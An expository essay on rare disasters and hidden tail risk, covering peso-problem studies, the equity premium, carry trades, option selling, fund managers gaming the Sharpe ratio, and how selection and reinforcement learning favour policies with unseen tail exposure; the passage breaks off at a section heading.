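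The peso problem can also affect interest rates within a single country. In October 1979, the US Federal Reserve stopped holding short-term interest rates steady, and they rose from an average of 7.6% in the mid-1970s to 15.3%. Many observers thought political pressure would force the Fed to reverse course, which it did in late 1982. Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, asked how likely traders had considered a reversal before it happened.

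The rate on a three-month deposit depends on where traders expect one-month rates to go. Lewis estimated how one-month rates behaved under each policy, then looked for the probability of a switch that best explained the three-month rates. Her first estimates were impossible, with negative probabilities of a switch within one month and probabilities above 100% within two. She then assumed that the Federal Reserve would not switch back within those two months, so that a monthly probability π implies a two-month probability of 1 − (1 − π)^2. This gave more sensible estimates of about 25–30% for one month and 45–50% for two. Traders expected interest rates to fall, so they accepted lower rates on three-month deposits and earned less than they would have by renewing one-month deposits.

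When Lewis let the monthly probability of a switch vary, her estimates ranged from about 4% in spring 1980 to 48% in summer 1981, when interest rates were at record levels and political pressure was strong. That timing makes the estimates more believable, but their size is hard to reconcile with rational traders. If the chance of a switch had been 25% a month, the policy would have had about a 1 in 30,000 chance of surviving for three years. Even at 10% a month, near the bottom of the margin of error for her most precise estimate, the chance is about 2%. Either traders greatly overestimated the risk of a switch, or the estimates reflect something else that was lowering three-month rates.

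## Whether unseen disasters explain high market returns

Three common ways of investing have paid more than standard theories of risk can justify: owning shares, borrowing in low-interest currencies to lend in high-interest ones, and selling options on stock indexes. Rare disasters could explain the extra return in two ways. The data may not include a disaster, as the peso data before August 1976 did not, which would make the measured average return higher than the true one. Alternatively, investors may demand a higher return for the risk of losing money when they need it most. In that case the high average is real, and would remain in data that included disasters at their true frequency.

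### Shares

Over the past century, US shares have earned about 7% a year more than short-term government debt. Economists call this gap the equity premium. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard model could account for less than one percentage point of it. In the model, the premium equals risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike uncertain consumption, multiplied by the variance of consumption growth. Economists usually put risk aversion between 2 and 5. If it is 4 and consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2%, the premium is 4 × 0.02², or 0.16%. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, calculates that a 7% premium would require risk aversion of 175.

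Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that the model had left out rare economic disasters. Mehra and Prescott replied that US history contained no one-year fall in consumption as large as the ones he assumed. They also suggested testing whether real interest rates fall when people think a disaster is more likely, as Rietz's explanation predicts. Barro points out that expected real interest rates in the United States were low during major wars, which fits that prediction.

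Barro answered the complaint about the size of the disasters with data from many countries. He counted every case in which a country's output per person fell by at least 15% from peak to trough, leaving out five that followed the end of a war. He found 60 in 35 countries during the twentieth century, a rate of 1.7% per country per year. The average fall was 29%, and the largest were 64%, in Germany and Greece during the Second World War. The United States had one, a fall of 31% in the Great Depression.

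In his model, the premium depends on how much shares lose in a disaster and how badly people need money at the time. If consumption falls by a fraction b, the value of an extra dollar is multiplied by 1/(1 − b)^γ, where γ is risk aversion. With γ at 4, a 29% fall makes an extra dollar worth about 4 times as much as usual, and a 64% fall makes it worth about 60 times as much. Barro also includes a probability q, about 40%, that government debt loses as much as shares do, usually through inflation. With p as the yearly probability of a disaster, rearranging his formula gives

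disaster part of the premium = p × (1 − q) × average of b × [1/(1 − b)^γ − 1]

For the 60 falls in his data, this is about 3.4%, which makes the total premium about 3.6%. Allowing for company debt, which magnifies shareholders' gains and losses, brings the premium closer to 7%.

In a sample with no disasters, the measured premium would be higher by p × (1 − q) × average b, which is only about 0.3 percentage points. So in Barro's model, it hardly matters whether the sample includes a disaster, because nearly all of the premium compensates investors for bearing the risk. His data on returns support this. In the seven largest rich economies, the premium averaged 7.0% from 1954 to 2004, a period without a major disaster, and 7.2% in longer samples, most of which include the Depression and the Second World War. However, the longer samples lack data for some of the worst periods, such as Germany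 in 1923–24 and 1945.

The calculation depends heavily on the Second World War, when all ten of the falls of 45% or more happened. Those ten falls supply about 85% of the disaster part of the premium. Barro assumes that government debt is equally likely to default in small and large disasters, but he finds that in the world wars debt did about as badly as shares. If debt lost as much as shares in all ten cases, those falls would add nothing to the gap between the two, and the model's premium before accounting for company debt would be about 1% at most.

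Ghosh and Julliard (2012), in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, answer "Probably not." Their main objection is that Barro's calculation treats each disaster as a single sudden fall, when the disasters lasted for years. Suppose consumption falls by 40% and γ is 4. If it falls all at once, an extra dollar becomes worth almost eight times as much. If the fall takes four years, consumption drops by about 12% each year, and the value of an extra dollar rises by only two-thirds each year. Applying the same formula to each year gives a premium for the slow disaster about an eighth as large as for the sudden one.

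To measure the effect, they combined ordinary US years with 58 episodes from 25 countries in which both the economy and the stock market fell sharply. When they treated each episode as lasting one year, a risk aversion of about 4 was enough to explain the premium at Barro's rate of one disaster every 59 years. When they used each episode's actual length, the required risk aversion rose to the mid-twenties. A risk aversion of 4 would then be enough only if a disaster began every 6.6 years. Chile, which had the most disasters of any country in Barro's data, had five in a century.

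Barro had argued that the length of a disaster may be secondary, because the start of a war puts a country into a period when a large fall is likely. That defense works only if people suffer from bad news about the future as soon as they hear it, which the standard formula leaves out. Models that include this effect can give a slow disaster much more weight. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, by Barro and José Ursúa, extends the data to consumption in 28 countries and output in 40, and still matches the equity premium with reasonable risk aversion. But its baseline also uses peak-to-trough falls, so the extra countries don't answer the objection about timing.

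Ghosh and Julliard also looked for the smallest change in the probabilities of the years in the US record that would remove the puzzle. When they generated artificial histories with the new probabilities, the puzzle rarely appeared. This is weaker evidence against Barro because the method can make the bad years in the record more likely but can't add a disaster worse than any of them.

### The carry trade

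Anyone who moved dollars into pesos in the early 1970s to collect the higher interest was making a carry trade. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues studied a portfolio of such trades in 20 currencies from 1976 to 2009 in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (2008, revised 2010). The portfolio earned 4.8% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, compared with 0.37 for US shares. Its returns had almost no correlation with the stock market or other standard measures of risk.

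To find out whether a disaster missing from the data could explain these profits, they used currency options. Whoever sells a put option on a currency has to charge for the chance of a crash, even if no crash has happened yet. The method works as follows:

1. An investor agrees today to buy a high-interest currency next month at a fixed price. She gains G on average in ordinary months and loses an unknown amount L in a disaster.
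2. A second investor makes the same trade and also buys a put option. If the currency crashes, he can sell it at the strike price, so he can't lose more than a known amount H. His average gain in ordinary months, K, is smaller because he pays for the option.
3. Neither trade needs any money at the start, so if markets price risk correctly, the gains and losses of each must balance. Let p be the probability of a disaster and M the value of an extra dollar in the disaster, relative to ordinary months. Then (1 − p) × G = p × M × L for the first investor, and (1 − p) × K = p × M × H for the second.
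4. Dividing one equation by the other gives L = H × G/K. The two numbers that nobody can observe, p and M, have canceled out.

In their options data, which cover six currencies from 1987 to 2009, G was 0.25% a month, K was 0.13%, and H was 1.05%. These figures give a disaster loss of about 2%. Their estimate after adjusting for other risks is 2.2%, with a margin of error from 1.0% to 3.3%. This is a small loss for a crash, only 1.3 standard deviations below the average month.

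A small loss can justify the profits only if an extra dollar is extremely valuable when the loss happens. Burnside and colleagues estimate that such a dollar would be worth about 93 times as much as usual, using a disaster probability of 1.7% a year from a later study of consumption. They checked this by applying the same method to US shares, with and without put options.

| | Carry trade | US shares |
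|---|---|---|
| Average return a year without options | 2.96% | 6.87% |
| Average return a year with options | 1.58% | −4.79% |
| Implied loss in the disaster month | 2.2% | 18.8% |
| Implied value of an extra dollar in the disaster | 93 times normal | 68 times normal |

They take the similarity of the last two figures as evidence that a common disaster explains both returns. This evidence is fairly weak, because the estimate of 93 has a standard error of about 48. The estimate is also hard to fit with Barro's data. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar becomes 93 times as valuable only if consumption falls by about 68%, more than the largest fall in output he found. A more frequent disaster would need a smaller value, about 12 if the probability were 1.1% a month, but a disaster that frequent had only a 5% chance of not occurring in the sample.

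Jurek (2013), in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, reached a different conclusion using options that pay only after a large fall. Burnside and colleagues had used options with strike prices close to the current exchange rate, which cost more because they also insure against ordinary falls. They had also hedged every currency against the US dollar. Someone who borrows yen to lend in Australian dollars doesn't need insurance against movements of the US dollar, so Jurek hedged each pair directly, with options on all 45 pairs of ten major currencies from 1999 to 2012.

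The hedged trades stayed profitable. Insurance against crashes reduced returns by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year, less than 10% of the total. With a generous allowance for the cost of trading options, the share rose to 20–30%, and Jurek concludes that crash risk explains at most a third of the profits. He calculates that the hedged profits would have fallen to zero if options had been priced for about 40% more volatility.

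Both studies found that the hedged trade still made money, but they interpret this in opposite ways. Jurek reasons that if crashes explained the profits, insuring against crashes would have removed them. Burnside and colleagues argue that the hedged investor still loses the cost of the option in a disaster, and that even this small loss matters if an extra dollar is then worth 93 times as much as usual. Jurek's conclusion is safer for sudden crashes because it doesn't rely on a value of money that nobody has observed. His method is less informative about slow declines. The carry trade lost 35% over a run of bad months in 2008, and buying new options each month at current prices gives little protection against such a decline.

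The estimates also vary with the data and the currencies. In Jurek's earlier draft, which used returns up to 2008, the hedged profits were statistically indistinguishable from zero once he removed exposure to the dollar. He reports that Farhi and colleagues fitted a model of crashes to option prices and attributed 46% of returns in 1996–2011 to disaster risk. In *Carry Trade and Currency Crash Risk* (2025), Kütük and van Wijnbergen compared hedged and unhedged trades that borrow dollars to lend in Turkish lira. They attribute 46–77% of the returns to crash risk, with an average of 62%. Using surveys of investors' expectations for the lira, they also found that expected returns were higher when option prices implied a greater risk of a crash. Crash risk may matter more for the lira than for the major currencies in Jurek's study.

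### Selling options on the stock market

One popular way to sell stock index options is the short straddle, which means selling a put and a call (a right to buy) with the same strike price. The seller keeps both premiums if the market barely moves and loses money if it moves far in either direction. Santa-Clara and Saretto (2004) report in *Option Strategies* that Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found an average gain of 3.15% a week from selling straddles balanced so that small market movements had no effect. The weekly standard deviation was 19%, and the yearly Sharpe ratio was 1.19, more than double the stock market's.

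Investors might have expected more crashes than happened. Santa-Clara and Saretto had 17 years of data with one crash, in October 1987. They calculate that crashes would have to be two or three times as frequent before an investor would stop wanting to sell options, and they call this implausible. But 17 years is too short a period to establish that. If crashes arrive at random at twice the observed rate, the chance of at most one in 17 years is 41%, and at three times the rate it is still 20%. Their better argument is that 1987 was exceptional in stock market history since the 1800s. Even at double the observed rate, there would have been about a dozen such crashes per century.

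*Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2007) examines how surprising the returns on index options would be if the options were fairly priced, using 215 months of data from August 1987 to June 2005. People who bought puts with a strike price 6% below the market lost an average of 57% a month. A put is a bet against the market, and the market usually rises, so a buyer should expect to lose money even at a fair price. Under the Black–Scholes model, the standard formula for option prices, the expected loss on such puts is 20–40% a month. The average loss should be compared with that range rather than with zero, which an ordinary t-test rejects with near certainty.

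They then simulated many histories of the same length with fairly priced options. With Black–Scholes, 8% of the histories had average returns at least as bad for buyers as the real ones. When they let the market's volatility change over time, 24% did. Single events also had a large effect on the real averages. Dropping the last five months of 1987 raises the average loss from 57% to 65%, and from October 2000 to February 2003 buyers gained an average of 67% a month. Eighteen years of data is therefore too little to rule out that puts were fairly priced, though these results don't show that they were.

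Straddles were harder to explain. Buyers lost 15.7% a month because option prices implied a volatility of about 17%, while the market's actual volatility was 15%. Broadie and colleagues found that a peso problem, extra pay for the risk of sudden jumps, or uncertainty about the market's true behavior could each produce expected monthly losses of 10–14%, close enough to the actual loss that the difference could be chance. Since all three fit, the data can't show which is right.

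Some of the sellers' profits were not available in practice. Exchanges require option sellers to deposit money, called margin, and to add more when the market moves against them. Santa-Clara and Saretto (2009) found that sellers of puts with a strike 10% below the market earned an average of 51% of the premium each month. But ordinary customers had to deposit an average of $29.60 of their own money for each dollar of premium, so they earned only about 1.7% a month on that deposit.

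Margin can also turn a temporary fall into a permanent loss. Santa-Clara and Saretto simulated a customer with no other source of cash who tried each month to sell puts with a strike 5% below the market, worth 10% of her capital. In 133 of 198 months, she couldn't meet the margin requirement for her full position. Their paper begins with a letter from the fund manager Victor Niederhoffer to his investors, sent after the market fell sharply on October 27, 1997. His funds had sold puts and couldn't meet the demand for margin. He wrote that the funds had been successful for a long time, and that waiting one more day might have saved most of the accounts.

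### Whether an unseen disaster can explain anything

As with the peso problem, the main objection to all these explanations is that they are too flexible, because some combination of the disaster's probability, the size of the loss and the value of money during the disaster will fit any steady gain. Burnside and colleagues admit that their method always produces values that fit, so they used the stock market as a check.

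The explanation can be tested when evidence other than the puzzling return fixes some of these numbers. Option prices constrain estimates of the size of the loss, and records from many countries constrain estimates of how often disasters happen and how large they are. The same disaster should also explain the returns on other assets, but Barro's theory explains these badly. Ghosh and Julliard found that making crashes more likely makes the standard model worse at explaining why some shares earn more than others, because nearly all shares fall together in a crash. They also cite a finding by David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin that the prices of stock index options imply much smaller falls in consumption than Barro-style models usually assume.

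Option prices have limits as evidence too, because they combine the probability of a disaster with the value of money when it happens. If a contract that pays $100 in a disaster costs $1, the disaster may have a 1% chance and leave the value of money unchanged, or it may have a 0.1% chance and make money ten times as valuable. Options can also be overpriced, and the studies of index options tested whether they were. When Kütük and van Wijnbergen compare hedged and unhedged trades, the difference includes any excess profit that option sellers make, so it may overstate the share that is fair payment for crash risk.

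Economists usually infer changes in disaster risk from asset prices, so using those estimates to explain asset prices is partly circular. Barro's original calculation avoids this problem because he took the frequency and size of disasters from output data. That made his theory easier to test and let Ghosh and Julliard trace its apparent success to the assumption that disasters happen all at once.

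## How hidden risk produces a good track record

Investors pay high prices for protection against crashes, so a fund manager can look skilled by selling it. He can build a good track record without being good at picking investments, as long as he finds buyers and is lucky enough to avoid a crash during the period when his investors are judging him.

### A fund that only sells puts

Lo invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated what it would have earned at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

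| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return per month | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation per month | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Value of $100 million after eight years | $2.7 billion | $367 million |

The fund gained at least 22.1% every year. Its only strategy was to sell S&P 500 puts each month, with at most three months to expiry and strike prices about 7% below the index. It started with $10 million and kept $1.66 of capital for every dollar of margin the exchange required.

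Its first trade shows how much risk this involved. On December 20, 1991, with the S&P 500 at 387, the fund sold 2,300 puts with a strike price of 360. It collected about $1.06 million for insuring $82.8 million of shares, more than eight times its capital. If the index had fallen 19% by the time the puts expired in March, the fund would have lost everything. The index had fallen about 20% in a single day in October 1987, four years earlier.

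The fund's worst stretch was in August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. It gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, which left it about 7% above its July value. The index had fallen only about 14% over August and September, so the recovery was weak evidence that the fund could survive a crisis, though an investor could easily have taken it as proof.

Even if puts were overpriced in those years, the fund reinvested its profits, so a single large fall could wipe out both those profits and the original capital. The economist James Hamilton points out on his blog, Econbrowser, that anyone who follows this strategy for long enough will eventually lose everything. The simulation also assumes that the fund's own sales don't push down the price of puts, which is reasonable for a fund of $10 million but less so for one of $2.7 billion.

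Few investors would pay hedge-fund fees for this strategy if they could see the puts, so Lo's second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, uses no options. A put seller's losses grow faster as the share price falls. A fund can get the same pattern by borrowing to hold shares, buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises. In Lo's example, the fund holds 7,057 shares at $40. Three weeks later, at $36.50, it holds 33,013. By week 25 the price is back above $40 and the fund holds 2,140.

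These trades copy the risk of selling a two-year put with a strike price of $25. The fund earns small profits from rebounds in place of the premium, but during a long decline it accumulates shares that keep losing value. The trades replicate the put only if prices move gradually enough for the fund to trade along the way. Someone who saw every trade across 500 stocks might mistake the manager for a bargain hunter. Lo concludes that a fund can disclose all its positions without making its risk clear.

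### Copying a skilled manager's returns

Lo's fund shows what one strategy would have earned in one period. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) worked out how likely an unskilled manager is to match any given record. They start with a fictional manager, Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by 10% a year.

Oz manages $100 million for his investors. He sells 111 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if a certain event happens by the end of the year. The market gives the event a 10% chance, so each contract sells for $100,000. He now has $111 million, enough to pay every contract in full, and he puts it into one-year government bonds that yield 4%. If the event doesn't happen, which has a 90% chance, the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. If it does happen, he pays out $111 million and has only the interest left, about $4.5 million.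 If he repeats this every year, his chance of five good years in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%.

The event that ruins Oz can be a market rise rather than a crash. In Foster and Young's example, it is an unusually large rise in the S&P 500, so an investor who tested the fund only against a falling market would miss the danger.

In the general version, the manager wants to beat a safe bond by a factor x each year, where x = 1.10 means ending the year with 10% more than the bond would have given. The theorem says that he can hit any series of targets x_1, x_2, ..., x_T, all at least 1, with probability at least

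1 / (x_1 × x_2 × ... × x_T)

The proof uses Oz's trick once a year. It is simplest to measure everything in units of the bond:

1. The manager starts the year with w units. He sells q options, each of which pays one unit if some event happens. He chooses an event for which the option's price, v, equals 1 − 1/x.
2. The sale brings in vq units. To be able to pay every option he needs q units in total, so w + vq = q. Solving for q gives q = w/(1 − v) = xw.
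3. If the event doesn't happen, he keeps all xw units and has beaten the bond by exactly the factor x. If it does happen, he hands over everything.
4. If the option's price is fair, the event has probability v, so he succeeds with probability 1 − v = 1/x. If buyers pay more than the fair price, as they often do for insurance, his chance is better than 1/x.
5. He repeats this every year with that year's target, and the probabilities multiply.

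At fair prices, the manager multiplies his money by x with probability 1/x and otherwise has nothing, so on average he only matches the bond. He can also copy a skilled manager's performance without knowing how she earns her returns. Foster and Young adapted this argument from David Gale, who proved in 1974 that the first player in the board game Chomp can always win, because if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could steal it. Gale's proof likewise doesn't show what the winning strategy is.

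Suppose a skilled manager beats a 5% bond by 10% every year for ten years. Her fund grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155 a year before fees. The mimic matches her returns in all ten years with probability 1/1.1^10, or 38.6%. A mimic who tried to beat the bond by only 2% a year would succeed for all ten years with probability 82%.

Both managers charge a common hedge-fund fee of 2% of the fund's year-end value plus 20% of the return above the bond. In a good year this comes to 2.3% + 2.1% = 4.4% of the money in the fund at the start of the year. On an initial $100 million, Foster and Young estimate that the mimic's expected fees over ten years are somewhat more than $40 million. A year-by-year calculation gives about $42 million, compared with about $74 million for the skilled manager. If the mimic lasts all ten years, he collects the same amount as the skilled manager.

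His investors could have earned 5% a year from the bond, but after his fees their money grows by only about 1% a year on average, and they have a 61% chance of losing everything within ten years. Both managers' fees are about 3.8% of the fund's expected year-end value.

An investor may start out thinking that a manager is equally likely to be skilled or a mimic. After ten perfect years, the investor should still see a 28% chance that the manager is a mimic, and it would take 31 perfect years to reduce that to 5%. Until he fails, the mimic attracts new money as fast as the skilled manager does. The risk of failure might deter a cautious mimic, but he could keep his total income close to the average by running several funds under different names, each selling options on unrelated events.

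The theorem assumes that the manager can find buyers for enough of these yes-or-no options at a fair price. If nobody trades them, he can approximate them by selling an ordinary call and buying another with a slightly higher strike price. The theorem also assumes that investors see only the fund's gains and losses. An auditor who found the options would probably understand them, but the manager needs them for only one day in each reporting period and can keep the fund in plain government bonds the rest of the time. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

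### The highest possible Sharpe ratio

Lo's fund and the mimic both rely on a period in which the disaster doesn't happen. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how far a manager can raise the true Sharpe ratio, which includes every possible disaster at its correct probability.

Suppose the year can end in one of several states, such as a crash, an ordinary year or a boom. Each state has a true probability p. It also has a market-implied probability p̂, which is the price of a contract that pays $1 in that state, scaled up slightly for interest so that the figures for all the states add up to 1. Let x be the strategy's return in a given state above the safe interest rate, and let m be the average of x. A manager can borrow at the safe rate to pay for the strategy, so at market prices the excess returns must be worth nothing in total:

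Σ p̂x = 0

Subtracting this zero from the average return gives

m = Σ px − Σ p̂x = Σ p(1 − p̂/p)x

The quantity 1 − p̂/p has an average of zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand side is therefore its covariance with the strategy's return, and a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation of x leaves the Sharpe ratio on the left and the standard deviation of 1 − p̂/p on the right. So the highest possible Sharpe ratio, S*, satisfies

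S*² = Σ p(p̂/p)² − 1 = Σ p̂²/p − 1

A strategy reaches this limit only if its returns move exactly in line with 1 − p̂/p:

x = m + (m/S*²) × (1 − p̂/p)

An invented example of such a strategy has an average excess return of 1% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.30, the highest possible for any strategy based on these three states.

| State | True probability (p) | Market-implied probability (p̂) | p̂/p | Return above the safe rate |
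|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 2% | 6% | 3.00 | −21.3% |
| Ordinary year | 58% | 60% | 1.03 | +0.6% |
| Boom | 40% | 34% | 0.85 | +2.7% |

The long left tail comes from the ratio p̂/p, which is highest in a crash, when an extra dollar is worth most. The best strategy sells the most protection where the price is highest relative to the risk, so its largest losses come in a crash. The ratio can't fall below zero, so even in good years the return can't exceed m + m/S*². In the standard model of share prices, the ratio and the losses both grow without limit as the crash gets worse.

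Giving up large gains can also raise the Sharpe ratio, because an unusually good year increases the standard deviation, which the ratio uses to measure risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who knew in advance which companies in each industry would do better than the rest. From 1981 to 1999, a portfolio based on their picks would have gained between 46% and 101% every year, yet its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26. If the portfolio had given up all gains above 46% each year, its returns would have been the same every year and its Sharpe ratio would have been infinite.

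They also worked out the limit for a stock index with an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a safe interest rate of 5%. Under the Black–Scholes model, the formula for one year becomes

S*² = e^((0.10/0.15)²) − 1 = 0.56

The maximum Sharpe ratio is then 0.748, compared with 0.631 for the index alone. A manager who holds the index and sells 0.84 of a call for each unit, at a strike price about 1% above the starting level, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling puts with a strike price 12% below the starting level and calls with one 12% above raises it to 0.743. The strategy with the maximum ratio has a skew of about −2.7, compared with +0.5 for the index. An investor who judged by the Sharpe ratio would think the manager was adding about two percentage points a year, but he has added nothing because all the options are fairly priced.

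That is a modest improvement, and it almost disappears over shorter periods. With returns measured monthly, the best strategy scores 0.194 and the index 0.192. Most of Capital Decimation Partners' 1.94 must therefore come from something else. In a similar model with normally distributed returns, when the index has a true yearly ratio of 1.00, the best strategy reaches only 1.31. Lo's fund probably scored higher because its sample contained no crash, and perhaps because the puts it sold were overpriced.

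The shape of the best strategy also depends on how the market prices extreme events. If share prices instead follow a log-Laplace distribution, p̂/p stops rising once the fall is large enough, and the best strategy limits its losses as well as its gains. The best strategy has a fat left tail when the price of protection, relative to the true odds of the crash, keeps rising as the crash gets worse.

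The exact maximum requires options at every strike price, but the example shows that one or two are nearly enough. In *Portfolio performance manipulation and manipulation-proof performance measures*, Ingersoll, Spiegel and colleagues (2007) found that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when trading costs are high.

### Doubling after a loss

A manager can also create a tail risk without options or any rare event in the market. A gambler bets 1 on a fair coin. If he loses, he keeps doubling his bet, to 2, then 4, then 8, until he wins. Whenever the win comes, it covers all his earlier losses and leaves him 1 ahead.

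With 127 units, he can afford seven losses in a row. In each round he gains 1 with probability 127/128 (99.2%) and loses all 127 with probability 1/128 (0.8%), so his average gain is exactly zero. These odds are close to the insurance seller's, and his chance of a clean record over 60 rounds is 62%. Each bet is a fair coin toss, so inspecting any one of them would not reveal the risk. The risk comes from the rule that links the bets, and finding it requires knowing what he will do after a loss.

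Brown, Gallagher and colleagues (2004), in *Informationless Trading*, simulated an investor who uses a doubling strategy with a stock index. He borrows to buy the index, and after each loss he borrows enough extra to recover all his losses the next time the index rises. With the same assumptions about the index as Goetzmann and colleagues, and 24 trading periods a year, doubling has a true Sharpe ratio of only 0.046, compared with 0.70 for the index.

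They then removed the investors who lost more than 200% of their initial position, since an employer would almost certainly fire them. The other 99.61% had a Sharpe ratio of 1.96. Doubling therefore has a very poor Sharpe ratio that looks excellent when only the survivors are counted, whereas the strategy that Goetzmann and colleagues derived actually has a high one.

Doubling requires credit because the bets grow exponentially during a losing run. With unlimited credit and enough time, it would be certain to make money, so economic theorists have to rule it out. Dybvig and Huang (1988), in *Nonnegative Wealth, Absence of Arbitrage, and Feasible Consumption Plans*, showed that forbidding negative wealth is enough to remove such free profits from standard models. Real lenders also set limits, but *Double or Nothing* (2004), a later draft by Brown and his co-authors, notes that many cases of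 doubling come to light only when someone discovers that the trader evaded credit limits or committed fraud to keep going.

A trader can start doubling without intending to deceive anyone. Brown and colleagues connect it to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which people tend to lock in gains but gamble to win back losses. Foster and Young also include managers who sincerely believe they can outsmart the market. Such a manager earns the same fees as a con artist who makes the same trades, and his investors face the same chance of ruin, so an investigation into his honesty could clear him without finding the risk.

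## Why selection and training favour hidden tail exposure

Tail risk can build up in an organization even when nobody wants or hides it. A firm that picks whichever of several policies looks best, or trains a program to earn higher scores, tends to end up with more tail risk whenever the results it uses include no disaster.

### Ranking policies by their results

Suppose a firm compares policies that differ only in their exposure, e, to the insurance seller's gamble. A policy with e = 1 takes the whole gamble, one with e = 0.5 takes half of it, and one with e = 0 takes none. Each period, a policy gains e with 99% probability and loses 150e with 1% probability. Its true average is −0.51e per period, so the best policy is e = 0.

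In a clean sample, each policy gains its e in every period, so the ranking is exactly backwards, with e = 1 first and e = 0 last.

How often this happens depends on whether one disaster hits all the policies at once. If it does, as in a market crash, there is a 54.7% chance that 60 periods pass without a disaster, in which case e = 1 wins. If the sample contains a disaster, e = 0 wins. With exposures spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's true average loss is about 0.28 a period. Picking a policy at random would lose about 0.26, so the firm would do slightly better by ignoring the data. A longer test helps when the disaster is shared, because the chance of a clean sample falls to 4.9% after 300 periods.

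If disasters strike each policy independently, a longer test helps much less. With 20 policies at e = 1, about 11 will still have clean records after 60 periods, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 8 million. A fully exposed policy is therefore almost certain to rank first, even ahead of a safe policy that earned 0.9 every period. After 300 periods, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 is clean, and the chance would be higher if the firm compared more policies.

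In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler used the name "optimizer's curse" for the general problem that the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated. Often the errors are unrelated to quality, so the winner is overrated but still a reasonable choice. But in this example a clean sample overrates each policy by 1.51e, so the firm is in effect selecting for exposure.

### Training by trial and error

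In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to earn more. Many methods follow the gradient, the direction of change that would raise the average reward fastest. Suppose the program can adjust only e. It runs a batch of periods, estimates how the average reward changes as e rises, and moves e a small step in the better direction. Because the reward is e times the gamble's result, the estimated slope is the gamble's average result in that batch.

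| Disasters in a batch of 60 | Probability | Estimated slope | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7% | +1 | Up |
| 1 | 33.2% | −1.5 | Down |
| 2 or more | 12.1% | about −4.6 on average | Down |

More than half of the batches push exposure up, but the others push it down harder, and the average slope over all batches is −0.51, which is correct. Gradient training therefore has a protection that a single ranking lacks, because if the program keeps training, disasters will enter its batches at their true frequency and outweigh the gains.

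*Small steps no more* (2025) proves a strong version of this for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions. With probability 1, a simple gradient method converges on the action with the highest true average, at any constant learning rate (the number that sets the size of each step). The hardest part of the proof is showing that the program never gets stuck repeating one action. As an action's probability approaches 1, the method's updates to it shrink toward zero, so the probability rises slowly enough that the program keeps trying at least one other action. It therefore keeps collecting evidence, which on average favors the best action.

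If the program faces the real odds, the insurance seller's gamble meets the theorem's conditions, because the rewards have fixed limits and no two actions have the same average reward. A program choosing between the gamble and staying out would eventually stay out, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), an earlier result of the same kind, left good guarantees for a limited number of steps to future work. Some faster methods lose the guarantee because they can commit to a bad action so quickly that they never try the others again.

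### When training does not correct itself

A program that trains in a simulator without the disaster gets a slope of +1 in every batch. Later training on real results may correct this only slowly. Suppose the program finishes in the simulator with a 99% probability of taking the gamble, then trains on real results using the method from *Small steps no more* with a learning rate of 0.01. Updates are very small when the probability is near 100%, so the first real disaster lowers it only to 98.97%. Bringing it down to 50% would take more than 10,000 periods on average.

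Even a correct simulator may produce too few disasters to learn from. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes this problem for self-driving cars, where most driving involves no danger and the program learns little about safety from it. The gradient estimate is right on average but varies widely from batch to batch. For the insurance seller, a batch needs about 3,500 periods before the true slope is two standard errors below zero. If the disaster were ten times rarer and ten times larger, the batch would need about 36,000.

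Developers can reduce the number of periods needed per batch by simulating disasters more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. *FIRE* (2022) does this to train a system that moves computing tasks between servers that occasionally fail. If a disaster happened in 20% of the seller's simulated periods, each would get a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and about 190 periods per batch would be enough. This works only when the developer already knows what the disaster is and roughly how likely it is.

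Another method avoids gradients and keeps the complete policies that score best. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, found that this kind of search handled rare events that gradient methods struggled with, but those events were rewards. When the rare events are losses, keeping the highest scorers again favours policies with hidden tail exposure, unless the tests include the disaster.

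The same thing happens at the end of ordinary training, when developers test several saved versions of a program, called checkpoints, and release the one that scores best. Suppose 20 checkpoints have exposures of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and each gets its own test of 60 periods. The winner will be the most exposed checkpoint with a clean test, and its exposure will average 0.96. This can happen even if the gradients were unbiased throughout training. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, warn that inaccurate evaluation of this kind could lead to catastrophic failures in use.

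### When training shrinks the loss

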